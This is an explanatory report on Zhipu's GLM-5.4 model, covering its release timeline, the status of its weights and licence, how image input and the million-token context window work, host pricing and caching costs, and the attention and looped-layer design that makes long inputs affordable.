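# Image input and the million-token context window in Zhipu's GLM-5.4

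## How the GLM-5 models came to accept images and a million tokens

GLM-5.4 is a large language model from Zhipu, a Beijing company that operates abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University, according to *ZhipuAI Releases GLM-5.1 on HuggingFace*, a short news item on an earlier model. The company opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November 2026 and to developers generally on 2 December. It is the fifth flagship in a line that began with GLM-5 in February 2026. Like the others, it is mainly for programming and for agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step.

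GLM-5.4 accepts images as well as text and can take an input of up to one million tokens, both of which matter a good deal for such work. Only the image input was new to the flagship, though some headlines presented both as the news of the release. Zhipu had been selling and giving away other models that accept images for some time.

### Tokens, parameters and images

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It writes an answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to fit the instructions, the documents or code that the user supplies, the conversation so far and the model's own output. As a rule of thumb, four tokens make about three English words, so 200,000 tokens are about 150,000 words, the length of a long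 novel, and a million tokens are about 750,000 words. The ratio is different for code and Chinese text.

Agents fill the context window quickly because every file they open and every error message they receive adds to the input. Once the window is full, the surrounding software has to drop or summarise something. A larger window delays this, but it does not guarantee that the model will find and use a detail 600,000 tokens back.

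Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Zhipu has usually published them, a practice known as open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models without going through the company. The GLM-5 flagships have roughly 750 billion parameters each but use only a small part of them at a time. Many of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's overview of its published code and weights, lists 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones for each of the three models. The computation per token is therefore closer to that of a 40-billion-parameter model, but the machine still has to hold all 744 billion parameters in memory.

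Published parameter totals differ slightly even for the same model. Z.ai's overview lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, while other descriptions give 753 billion, so a small difference between versions is not evidence that the model grew. Mistral, a French AI company that also sells access to GLM-5.4, lists "750B Active Parameters" in its specifications table, but that figure is almost certainly the total parameter count.

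A text-only model cannot take in a picture, so the user must describe it in words or use a separate program to extract its text. A model that accepts images has an extra component, a vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens that the language model can process alongside the text tokens. Image tokens also take up room in the context window, so a long series of screenshots or scanned pages leaves less room for code and conversation. GLM-5.4 accepts images but outputs only text, including code that draws things.

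### Five flagships in ten months

| Model | Release in 2026 | Context window (tokens) | Input | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February | 200,000 | Text | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 200,000 | Text | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June to subscribers, 16 June as open weights | 1 million | Text | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 1 million | Text | Z.ai's own, close to MIT |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November to subscribers, 2 December through the API | 1 million | Text and images | Unconfirmed |

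For GLM-5, Zhipu roughly doubled the parameter count from GLM-4.5's 355 billion and increased the training text from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. It also adopted a sparse attention method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, in which each token attends to a selected subset of earlier tokens instead of all of them. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu's GLM-5 Team, gives an average gain of about 20% over the preceding GLM-4.7 on eight tests of reasoning, coding and agent work. Z.ai's specification page, also titled *GLM-5*, lists text as the only input and a context window of 200,000 tokens.

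GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and had the same 200,000-token window. Z.ai advertised it for long tasks, saying that it keeps improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls, whereas earlier models stopped making progress. Sessions that long can exceed the window, since a thousand tool calls that return 500 tokens each add up to 500,000 tokens.

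The context window grew fivefold with GLM-5.2. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai gave subscribers the model on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Z.ai's overview presents the million-token context as a first for the line. The company made inputs of that length practical partly by reducing the computation that sparse attention needs.

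Z.ai described the million-token context as "lossless" from the start, on its specification page *GLM-5.2*. The page also describes months of special training for long programming tasks and supports its claims with scores on FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon, three tests of long technical jobs. Good scores on these tests are some evidence that the model can handle long jobs, but they do not measure how much of a full million-token input it can recall, because an agent can finish a long job well without needing most of what it read earlier.

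The same page recommends GLM-5.2 for debugging phone apps using screenshots, although it lists text as the model's only input. The model would need a separate tool to turn the screenshots into text, and a flagship that accepts images can skip that step.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, still text-only and still with a million-token window. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the published weights, lists the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai ran the programming tests SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench with a limit of one million tokens, and DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3.0 with a limit of 400,000. The card does not report how many tokens the tasks actually used.

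GLM-5.4 then added image input to the flagship model and kept its million-token window. It is also Z.ai's first Loop Transformer, the company's name for a model that runs a group of its layers more than once with the same weights. 吕 (2026) wrote in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5, a much larger model with about 3 trillion parameters, in December.

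### What was new in November

Users of Zhipu's flagship had already had the million-token window for five months, through GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, when TechNode published *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The headline shows how the confusion about the window arises, since a reader could easily conclude from it that both features arrived with GLM-5.4. The article itself describes visual understanding as an addition, but mentions the million-token window only as something the subscription menu lists.

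Image input is new only to Zhipu's flagship model. The company has long kept a separate series of vision models, with a V in their names. The navigation of Z.ai's *GLM-5* collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists GLM-4.1V-Thinking, GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.6V. In June, Willison named GLM-5V-Turbo as the latest of that family and noted that its weights were not open. For most of 2026, then, Zhipu's best programming model could not take a screenshot, and customers who needed that had to pick a different product.

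GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller sibling of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters and 18 billion active, had already narrowed that divide. TechNode called it the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series and listed text, images, videos and visual documents among its inputs. "Natively" usually means that a model learned from images and text together, rather than having vision added later. That may explain why TechNode called it the first, even though GLM-5V-Turbo, which belongs to the separate vision family, came earlier.

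Flash also had a context window of one million tokens, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM serving software. Flash's model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that on 2 September Hugging Face showed 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full GLM-5.3. Zhipu had therefore offered image input and a million-token window in one model, with weights free to download, more than two months before GLM-5.4. In November it brought both features to a flagship more than twice the size of Flash.

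### The release of GLM-5.4 and the status of its weights

The model appeared in the menu of the Coding Plan, Z.ai's subscription for programmers, in the early afternoon of 23 November, Beijing time, before Zhipu had announced it. TechNode noted that the company had not yet published a technical introduction. Zhipu announced the model within hours. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), another Yicai report, gave the terms: all Coding Plan subscribers could use the model at once, the API would open after a safety assessment, and Zhipu planned to publish the weights "responsibly". An API lets developers send requests to a model from their own software and pay by use.

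Willison (2026) tried the model the same day and had to buy a subscription to use it. His article, *GLM-5.4*, also quotes the launch post, in which Z.ai promised to release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but gave no date. The Spanish news agency Europa Press accordingly described the weights as closed in the headline of its report the next day, *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026), which was correct at the time.

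On 2 December Zhipu opened the API at the previous model's price. *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), reported this but did not mention the weights. The claim that the weights became public the same day comes from *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex. It labels the model "Open weights", dates its release to 2 December and links to a repository under Z.ai's name on Hugging Face. The listing is second-hand, because ModelIndex takes its data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts. Its licence field contains only the words "Open weights" and does not name a licence.

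The list of companies serving the model is better evidence. By 3 December ModelIndex listed six hosts besides Z.ai, including Baseten, Crusoe and Modal. Mistral, which is not on that list, announced on 2 December that it had GLM-5.4 running on its European infrastructure "on day zero", and it describes the outside models it offers as open-weight. A company needs a copy of the weights to run a model on its own machines. Z.ai could have supplied copies privately, as developers of closed models do with large cloud companies, but private deals with seven hosts at once would be strange for a model it had just promised to open.

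A nine-day wait for GLM-5.4's weights would also fit Z.ai's past practice. The company published GLM-5.2's weights three days after releasing the model to subscribers. It promised GLM-5.3's weights within two weeks of launch and, according to noze, published them on 25 August, three days before that deadline. Z.ai therefore very likely published GLM-5.4's weights on 2 December, though the evidence comes from hosts and a catalogue, and there is no announcement of the weights from Z.ai to confirm the date.

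The licence is less certain, because Z.ai changed its practice over the summer. It released GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 under plain MIT terms. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze found to follow the MIT text almost word for word apart from one added condition. The condition applies to companies that sell access to the model as a service and let customers run or fine-tune it with real control over inputs or settings. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than 10 billion dollars in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Finished products that contain the model are exempt, and so are services that only relay requests to someone else's copy.

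Neither Mistral nor ModelIndex gives the license terms for GLM-5.4. If Z.ai reused the GLM-5.3 license, a small company or a university could do nearly everything with the weights that the MIT license would allow, but the largest cloud providers would need Z.ai's approval before selling access to the model.

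## What the published specifications say about images, length and price

Several companies that sell access to GLM-5.4 have published its specifications. They agree that it reads text and images and takes in about a million tokens, and most charge $1.40 per million tokens of fresh input. They disagree about video, the longest answer the model can write and the discount for input it has already processed. The two most complete lists are Mistral's announcement and ModelIndex's price page, *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed*.

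| | Mistral | ModelIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text and images | Text, images and video |
| Context window | "Up to 1M tokens" | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Longest output | 128,000 tokens | 943,718 tokens |
| Price of a million input tokens | $1.40 | $1.40 at Z.ai |
| Price of a million cached input tokens | $0.14 | $0.26 at Z.ai |
| Price of a million output tokens | $4.40 | $4.40 at Z.ai |

Mistral itself serves the model, so its figures describe a service it sells. ModelIndex's figures are second-hand, and an automatic catalogue like this can mistakenly list a default value as a property of the model.

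### Images and video

GLM-5.4 almost certainly accepts images. Mistral lists "image" among the model's supported capabilities and tells customers that their agents can work from screenshots and diagrams. ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, opened access to the model on 2 December and described visual understanding as a new feature, according to 第一财经's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026). A product card at the foot of Mistral's page labels GLM-5.4 "Text-to-text", but the label is probably left over from the text-only GLM-5.3, which Mistral also sells. The page also gives the wrong figure for active parameters.

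The sources are less clear about whether GLM-5.4 accepts video. ModelIndex lists video as an input, and a Chinese reviewer describes it as officially supported, but Mistral mentions only images. The launch publicity often mentions video but doesn't settle the question. Volcano Engine's notice, for example, says that GLM-5.4 extends programming to video production, which means writing code that generates or edits a video, and a model could do that without accepting video as input.

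Z.ai's earlier vision models make the catalogue's entry believable. The company's specification page for *GLM-5V-Turbo*, a vision model for programming, lists video, images, text and files as inputs, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash also accepts video. If GLM-5.4 were limited to still images, Z.ai would have had to drop a feature that both models share.

Mistral may not mention video because it has not added support yet. To accept video, a host has to run software that fetches the clip and picks out frames, and a host that opened on the first day could reasonably have left this for later. Video input probably works through Z.ai's own API, but customers of other hosts would need to check. ModelIndex lists input types for the model as a whole, so its entry does not show which of the seven hosts in its table accept video.

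Neither Mistral nor ModelIndex specifies which image formats the model accepts, how large an image can be, how many images fit in one request or how many tokens each one uses. Developers need the token count to estimate a bill. Mistral and ModelIndex also don't list files as an input type, though Z.ai does for Flash and GLM-5V-Turbo. Someone with a long PDF might therefore have to turn it into text or page images before sending it to GLM-5.4.

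GLM-5.3-Flash is the closest guide to the format of a request with an image. The sample code on its model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, puts a photograph's web address and the question "What animal is on the candy?" in one user message as separate items. Z.ai's API accepts either a web address, which the company recommends, or the image itself encoded as text. To send several images, a developer adds an item for each. GLM-5.4 probably uses the same format, since that would let customers switch models without rewriting their programs.

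### How an image becomes tokens

A language model looks up each text token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called a vector. All later computation uses these vectors. A picture has no entries in that table, so the vision encoder produces vectors from the pixels instead.

Software first resizes the image slightly so that it divides evenly into small squares, commonly 14 by 14 pixels in open models. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so one square holds 588 numbers, which a first layer converts into a vector. At this point each vector describes only its own square, which might show part of a letter or the corner of a button.

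The squares then pass together through the layers of the vision encoder. In each layer, the vector for one square takes in information from the others, so the vector for a square containing a short diagonal stroke can represent it as part of an "A" in a heading. The encoder in GLM-5.3-Flash has 24 layers and handles images and video, according to Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools. The language model that receives the encoder's output has 45 layers.

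Many models then merge neighbouring squares, often four into one, to save space. A small network, usually called a projector, converts each merged vector to the length that the language model expects. These converted vectors are the image tokens. Unlike text tokens, they do not correspond to entries in a vocabulary, so nobody can print them out as readable text.

Finally, the software inserts the image tokens into the sequence where the user put the picture. In the candy example, they come before the tokens of the question. The language model then processes the whole sequence together, and it can use the image tokens that show the candy when it processes the word "animal".

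Text runs in a single line, while an image has height and width. If the model only numbered the image tokens from first to last, two squares that touch vertically could have numbers far apart. NVIDIA's documentation for the older GLM-4.5V describes a position code that addresses this by dividing the numbers that record a token's position into groups of 8, 12 and 12. In the usual form of this method, the first group stands for time, which matters for video, and the other two for height and width. GLM-4.5V also accepted images of different resolutions and several images in one conversation.

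The number of tokens an image uses depends on its size. If a model divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide and merges every four into one token, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot gives 10,764 squares and 2,691 tokens. These settings are an example from common practice, and GLM-5.4 may use others or shrink large images first. With these settings, about 390 such screenshots would fill the million-token window.

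At that rate, one screenshot takes as much room as about 2,000 English words, so a 50-word error message uses far fewer tokens as pasted text than as a picture. Halving the screenshot's width and height would cut it to about 650 tokens, though small print might become unreadable. An image is worth the tokens when it shows layout, colour or the shape of a diagram, because a written description of these is long and usually incomplete.

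A one-minute video sampled twice a second has 120 frames, which would use about 323,000 tokens if each frame used as many as the screenshot. Models usually avoid this by shrinking frames, merging neighbouring ones or sampling less often. All three lose detail, so saying that a model accepts video is not very informative without the sampling rate and frame size.

GLM-5.4's encoder could differ from all of these. Zhipu has developed a newer one, CogViT, for fine visual detail, but neither Mistral nor ModelIndex names the encoder in GLM-5.4. It is also unclear how Zhipu trained GLM-5.4 to use images. ModelIndex calls its vision "native", which would suggest that it learned from text and images together, as Flash did from a mixed collection of 30 trillion tokens. But Mistral says that GLM-5.4 reuses layers of the GLM-5 base model, which was a text model. If so, Zhipu must have added vision in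 later training, and "native" may only mean that the model reads images without a separate tool.

### A million tokens in, 128,000 out

The figure of one million is rounded. ModelIndex lists 1,048,576 tokens (2 to the power of 20) for all seven hosts in its table. The extra 48,576 tokens equal about 36,000 English words.

The maximum output length also matters, because a model that can read a large program may not be able to rewrite it in one answer. Mistral gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, as does *GLM-5.4 Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026), an article by a cloud engineer in Germany that draws on Z.ai's release notes. Alibaba Cloud, which hosts the earlier GLM-5.2, lists a similar maximum of 131,072 tokens (128 × 1,024) for that model.

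ModelIndex's much higher figure of 943,718 tokens is very probably wrong. It is exactly 90% of 1,048,576, rounded down, so it looks like a default that some catalogue calculates when a host has not stated a limit. A developer who relied on it and requested a 500,000-token answer would probably get an error or an answer that stops early.

Answers usually count towards the context window. If GLM-5.4's do, a program that reserves the full 131,072 tokens for the answer can send at most 917,504. But Alibaba Cloud lists the whole 1,048,576 tokens as the maximum input for GLM-5.2, and Mistral describes GLM-5.4 as taking "up to 1M tokens in". Hosts may count differently, so an agent that fills the window to the last few per cent could work with one host and fail with another.

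Coding Plan subscribers also have to enter the right model name. Techkoll's *Zhipu lägger GLM-5.4 i Coding Plan med bildstöd och en miljon token* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cites IT Home in reporting that the plan's menu marked the model "1M" and "visual" and that subscribers selected it by entering "glm-5.4". Aleinikov gives a second name, "glm-5.4[1m]", for the million-token version.

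The "[1m]" suffix is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which many Coding Plan subscribers use with Z.ai's models. Claude Code summarises the older part of a session when the session gets too long, and the suffix sets the window it works with to a million tokens. Without the suffix, it may use a smaller window and summarise much earlier than the model requires. A subscriber could then blame the model for losing details that Claude Code had stopped sending.

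### What the hosts recommend it for

Mistral suggests three uses. Coding agents can run long sessions on large codebases and keep many files in view. Other agents can plan a task, call tools and check their own work. "Visual coding" starts from a screenshot of an interface or from an architecture diagram, which shows how the parts of a software system connect.

The Chinese hosts put more weight on work outside ordinary software. Volcano Engine lists video production, game development, 3D modelling and mechanical design. China's National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed platform that gives companies access to computing power and models, added GLM-5.4 on 3 December. *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (赵广立, 2026), a China Science Daily report, gives a similar list for this platform. Z.ai uses the term "Generalized Coding" for the idea that a program can output a game level or a machine part, so a model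 that writes good programs can make one.

Image input matters in such work mainly because the model can look at what it has made. Code for a 3D scene may run without an error and still produce a chair that floats above the floor. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai advises users to have the model build a scene in the 3D program Blender, render it from fixed camera positions, inspect the pictures and correct the faults, and to repeat this at least four times. For web pages, it advises taking screenshots of the finished pages and comparing them with the originals. If each picture used as many tokens as the screenshot above, four rounds with three camera positions would add about 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window.

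A line of code takes very roughly ten tokens, so a project of 100,000 lines would fill the million-token window before the agent had done anything. Many company codebases are several times larger. An entire small or medium-sized project can fit in the window, but in a bigger one the agent still has to search for the relevant files and leave the rest out.

All of these are intended uses. Mistral's announcement contains no test results for them, and neither do the two Chinese notices.

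### Prices and hosts

Mistral and Zhipu both charge GLM-5.3's list price, which Mistral gives as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. ModelIndex lists the same two prices for Z.ai, so they are fairly reliable. It lists no separate input price for images, which suggests that image tokens cost the same as text tokens.

The price of cached input varies more. Each request to a language model normally has to contain the entire conversation so far. With context caching, the host stores the results of its work on that text and reuses them when the next request begins in the same way. This avoids most of the computation, and the host passes on part of the saving. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million cached tokens, less than a fifth of the full price, though this figure comes only from the ModelIndex catalogue. Mistral and Baseten charge $0.14.

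Prime Intellect was the cheapest of the seven hosts when ModelIndex updated its page on the morning of 3 December, at $1.20 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $4.00 for output. Crusoe, Friendli, Inferact and Modal matched Z.ai's prices. Z.ai's own service had the lowest availability, 88.0%, while the other six were between 99.1% and 100%. The API had been open for less than a day, so the low figure probably reflects heavy demand at launch and is a poor guide to availability in later months.

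Hosts can also differ in how precisely they store the model's parameters. ModelIndex lists Z.ai, Baseten and Crusoe as using FP8, a format with eight bits per number, and Inferact as using a related eight-bit format. It gives no format for the other three. Lower precision saves memory but can slightly change a model's answers, so two hosts that charge the same price may give slightly different answers.

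The model is also available through subscriptions, which do not charge by the token in this way. ByteDance had already added GLM-5.4 to Doubao Work, its assistant for office tasks, where subscribers can select it from a menu. The National Supercomputing Internet includes it in a discounted subscription called Token Plan. Z.ai's Coding Plan measures use in points and charges half as many during off-peak hours and at weekends. Aleinikov reports that Z.ai raised the plan's weekly token allowance by 50% when it launched GLM-5.4.

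### What a long session costs

A request that fills a million-token window costs about $1.40 at Z.ai's listed price, before any output, and one at the exact limit of 1,048,576 tokens costs $1.47. That is cheap for one question about a large set of documents, but an agent may make dozens or hundreds of requests in a session, each of which resends the earlier conversation.

An agent that makes fifty calls of 800,000 tokens each sends 40 million input tokens, which cost $56 at the full price. If the host caches the text after the first call, that call costs $1.12 and each of the other 49 costs about 21 cents. The total is then $11.31, which is 80% less.

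The cached price then matters much more than the ordinary one, as the same session shows at different hosts:

| Host | Input | Cached input | Fifty calls without caching | Fifty calls, all but the first cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, Crusoe, Friendli, Inferact, Modal | $1.40 | $0.26 | $56.00 | $11.31 |
| Mistral, Baseten | $1.40 | $0.14 | $56.00 | $6.61 |
| Prime Intellect | $1.20 | $0.10 | $48.00 | $4.88 |

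Mistral and Z.ai advertise the same input and output prices, but this session costs 42% less at Mistral.

Real sessions usually begin small and grow. If the first call has 50,000 tokens and each later one adds 15,000, the fiftieth has 785,000. The fifty calls total about 20.9 million tokens, which cost $29.23 at Z.ai without caching. With caching, the user pays full price for each token the first time it is sent and the lower price each time after that, which reduces the bill to $6.32.

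These figures assume that the cache works every time. Hosts usually delete stored text after a while, so the full price may apply again if an agent waits an hour for a test to finish. If ten of the 49 later calls in the first example missed the cache, the cost at Z.ai would rise from $11.31 to $20.43.

Caching also makes it expensive to delete a single old screenshot. A host can normally reuse its stored work only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one. If an agent with 800,000 tokens of history deletes a screenshot 100,000 tokens from the start, nearly 700,000 later tokens are charged at full price again, and the next call costs about $1.00 instead of 21 cents. The deletion saves less than a tenth of a cent on each later call, so recovering the extra cost would take more than a thousand calls. It is cheaper to leave the screenshot in place or to remove many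 old items at once.

Output adds relatively little to the cost of sessions like this. At its highest effort setting, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own programming test, which would cost 33 cents at the current price. GLM-5.4 may write more or less, but even three times as much output would cost about a dollar, compared with $11.31 for the cached input in the fifty-call example.

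## How the design makes a million-token input affordable

Hosts can sell a full million-token request for about $1.40 partly because Zhipu has changed how its models store and access earlier text. At that length, an ordinary Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, would do roughly 40 times as much computation for each new token. Most of the savings came with GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. The loop in GLM-5.4 adds computation, and much of the engineering around it keeps it from making long inputs more expensive.

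### Two costs that grow with the input

A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers the token exists as a hidden state, a list of 6,144 numbers in GLM-5, and every layer adjusts that list. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. It computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of every earlier token to get a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

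output(t) = Σ softmax(q(t) · k(s) / √d) × v(s), for all s ≤ t

Here t is the current token, s runs over that token and all earlier ones, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so for an input of L tokens:

comparisons per layer = L(L + 1) / 2

An input of 200,000 tokens needs 20 billion comparisons in each layer. A million-token input is five times as long but needs 500 billion comparisons, 25 times as many. Computer scientists write this growth as O(L²), where L is the input length.

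The other cost is memory. Each new token of an answer needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The host keeps them in the key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again:

cache size = L × N × w × b

N is the number of layers, w is how many numbers each layer stores per token, and b is the number of bytes per number. The cache grows only in proportion to the input, but each session needs its own, while all users share one copy of the weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, treats these two demands as the main limits on ordinary attention.

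### Compressed keys and values

GLM-5 has 64 attention heads in each layer, and each head has a 256-number key and a 256-number value for every token. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. With 78 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens would take up 5.4 terabytes.

The model avoids this with multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek method. Each layer compresses a token's keys and values into a single vector of 512 numbers, from which it can compute the keys and values for all 64 heads. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position, according to SemiAnalysis's listing of the model's configuration file. The total of 576 numbers is 57 times fewer than full storage, which shrinks the cache to 94 gigabytes. Grouped-query attention, the more common method that GLM-4.5 used, lets several heads share the same keys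 and values. The version Zhipu compared with latent attention stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, so it would need 335 gigabytes.

Compression lowered quality somewhat at first. The technical report, *GLM-5*, gives a score of 38.5 on the programming test HumanEval for grouped-query attention and 33.5 for the compressed method under Zhipu's usual training recipe. Zhipu then changed the recipe so that the weights of different heads could update at different scales, which raised the compressed method's score to 36.7. The report describes the two methods as matched after this change, which is roughly true across the four tests it lists.

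While the model writes its answer, each comparison in the compressed method also takes more arithmetic, because it multiplies 576 numbers instead of 128. Zhipu partly offset this by using a third fewer heads and making each head larger. But compression doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, which is the bigger problem at a million tokens.

### Sparse attention and its indexer

DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the number of comparisons in the main attention step. Before that step, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token. It has its own 32 heads, which use vectors of 128 numbers. Each head takes the dot product of its query for the current token and the earlier token's key, and sets negative results to zero. The indexer then combines the 32 results into one score. The layer runs ordinary attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one earlier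 token in 512 at the end of a full window.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, describes the saving as a reduction in main attention computation from O(L²) to O(Lk), where L is the input length and k is 2,048. Computation in that step then grows only in proportion to the input. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its own computation remains O(L²) in each layer. Each indexer operation takes about a tenth as much compute as one in the main attention, because the indexer has fewer heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic.

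Zhipu added sparse attention to GLM-5 after most of the training. For the first 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer, which selects the tokens the model attends to, to reproduce the weights that full attention gave each token. Each step used 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens. Zhipu then trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it to using only the selected tokens. The change took relatively little training, since DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for its own model.

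The GLM-5 report says that attention computation falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences. That is far less than you might expect from the figure of one token in 512, partly because the report discusses shorter inputs, of about 128,000 tokens, and partly because the indexer still scores every token.

Quality held up well at 128,000 tokens. On two tests that hide items in a long text, the sparse version scored 100.0 and 97.0, against 100.0 and 95.5 for full attention. It did better on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage (86.0 against 79.7), and worse on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents (63.0 against 66.3).

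### IndexShare: one indexer for four layers

At a million tokens, the indexers account for the largest share of the model's computation. The published dimensions allow a rough count of the multiplications needed for one new token at the end of a full window. An indexer does 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications for each earlier token. The main attention does 69,632 for each token it attends to, because each of its 64 heads does 576 for the comparison and 512 for the average. The rest of the model does about 40 billion, one for each active parameter.

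| Billions of multiplications per new token | Main attention | Indexers | Rest of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention with a compressed cache | 5,695 | 0 | 40 | 5,735 |
| Sparse attention with an indexer in every layer | 11 | 335 | 40 | 386 |
| Sparse attention with IndexShare | 11 | 84 | 40 | 135 |

With an indexer in every layer, as in GLM-5, choosing which tokens to consult would take 87% of the work. Much of that selection is redundant. Bai and colleagues found that adjacent layers in a 30-billion-parameter model share 70% to 100% of their chosen tokens.

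GLM-5.2 therefore runs the indexer in one layer and reuses its selection in the next three. Z.ai calls this IndexShare. Its overview, *GLM-5*, reports that IndexShare cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens. The count above gives 386 / 135, or 2.86, so the company's figure matches the published dimensions. GLM-5.3 kept this arrangement.

The saving is smaller on shorter inputs, where the indexers have less to score. At 200,000 tokens, the same count gives a factor of 1.7. Running time also falls by less than the number of operations, because the indexer's arithmetic is fast and moving data takes time too. Bai and colleagues removed three quarters of the indexers from GLM-5 and measured a speedup of at least 1.3 times beyond 100,000 tokens. On the smaller model, the time to read a 200,000-token input fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds, and writing sped up from 58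 to 86 tokens per second.

The choice of which indexers to remove mattered a lot. When Bai and colleagues kept every fourth indexer in the smaller model without further training, its average over five long-context tests fell from 50.2 to 43.0. The average was 49.9 with the same number of indexers when they used a search that removes indexers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least harms the model's predictions.

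Retraining also worked. Bai and colleagues trained each remaining indexer to match the average attention of all the layers it serves. A model that simply kept every fourth indexer then scored 50.6, against 51.0 for a comparable model with all its indexers. GLM-5.2 uses the same pattern. SemiAnalysis lists one layer with its own indexer followed by three that share it, throughout the 78 layers. Z.ai presumably trained the model with this pattern in place, because adding it afterwards would have been risky.

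Sharing forces four layers to use the same tokens, even where they would have selected different ones. *LatentIndex* (2026) proposes a compromise: a group of layers shares one compact store of indexer keys, but each layer still makes its own selection. This saves memory but requires more scoring than IndexShare.

GLM-5.2 also became better at drafting several tokens ahead. A small extra layer predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them together, so one pass can yield several tokens. SemiAnalysis reports that in Z.ai's tests, the average number of tokens accepted at a time rose from 4.56 to 5.47. The drafting layer runs its indexer only for the first predicted token and reuses the result for the others.

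### The loop in GLM-5.4

GLM-5.4 has 78 layers too, but a token goes through some of them twice. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article based on Z.ai's launch post, gives the order from the post's diagram. Layers 1 to 26 run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice with the same weights, and the last 24 layers then run once. Each token therefore passes through 26 + 28 + 28 + 24 = 106 layers, although the model stores weights for only 78.

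The aim is to do more computation per token without adding parameters. Z.ai argues that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need the extra computation more than stored knowledge. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Willison noted that three days before GLM-5.4, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini, a model that runs its middle layers three times.

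Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. Z.ai avoided this by converting the finished GLM-5 base model through further training, but the conversion changed the inputs to the later layers. In GLM-5, layer 55 always received a hidden state that 54 layers had adjusted, whereas with the loop it receives one that has gone through 82. The numbers in the hidden state grew from one pass to the next, and the later layers got inputs unlike any they had received in training.

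Z.ai's solution was a gate, a small learned control that sets how much of each pass's result goes into the hidden state. In its simplest form, such a gate works like this:

new state = old state + g × update

If g is 0, the pass changes nothing, and if g is 1, the pass applies its full update. GLM-5.4 computes a separate gate value for each token and each pass. Z.ai found that after training, the first pass makes small changes, which are larger on harder tokens, and the second applies its full update. The gate does not save computation, because both passes always run.

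A loop could also have greatly increased the computation needed for long inputs. If the second pass ran its own indexers, each would have to score up to a million tokens again. GLM-5.4 instead reuses the tokens selected in the first pass. Z.ai says this performs nearly identically to selecting again, though it has published no numbers for the comparison. Its only controlled results for the loop come from a 30-billion-parameter model and cover the loop as a whole.

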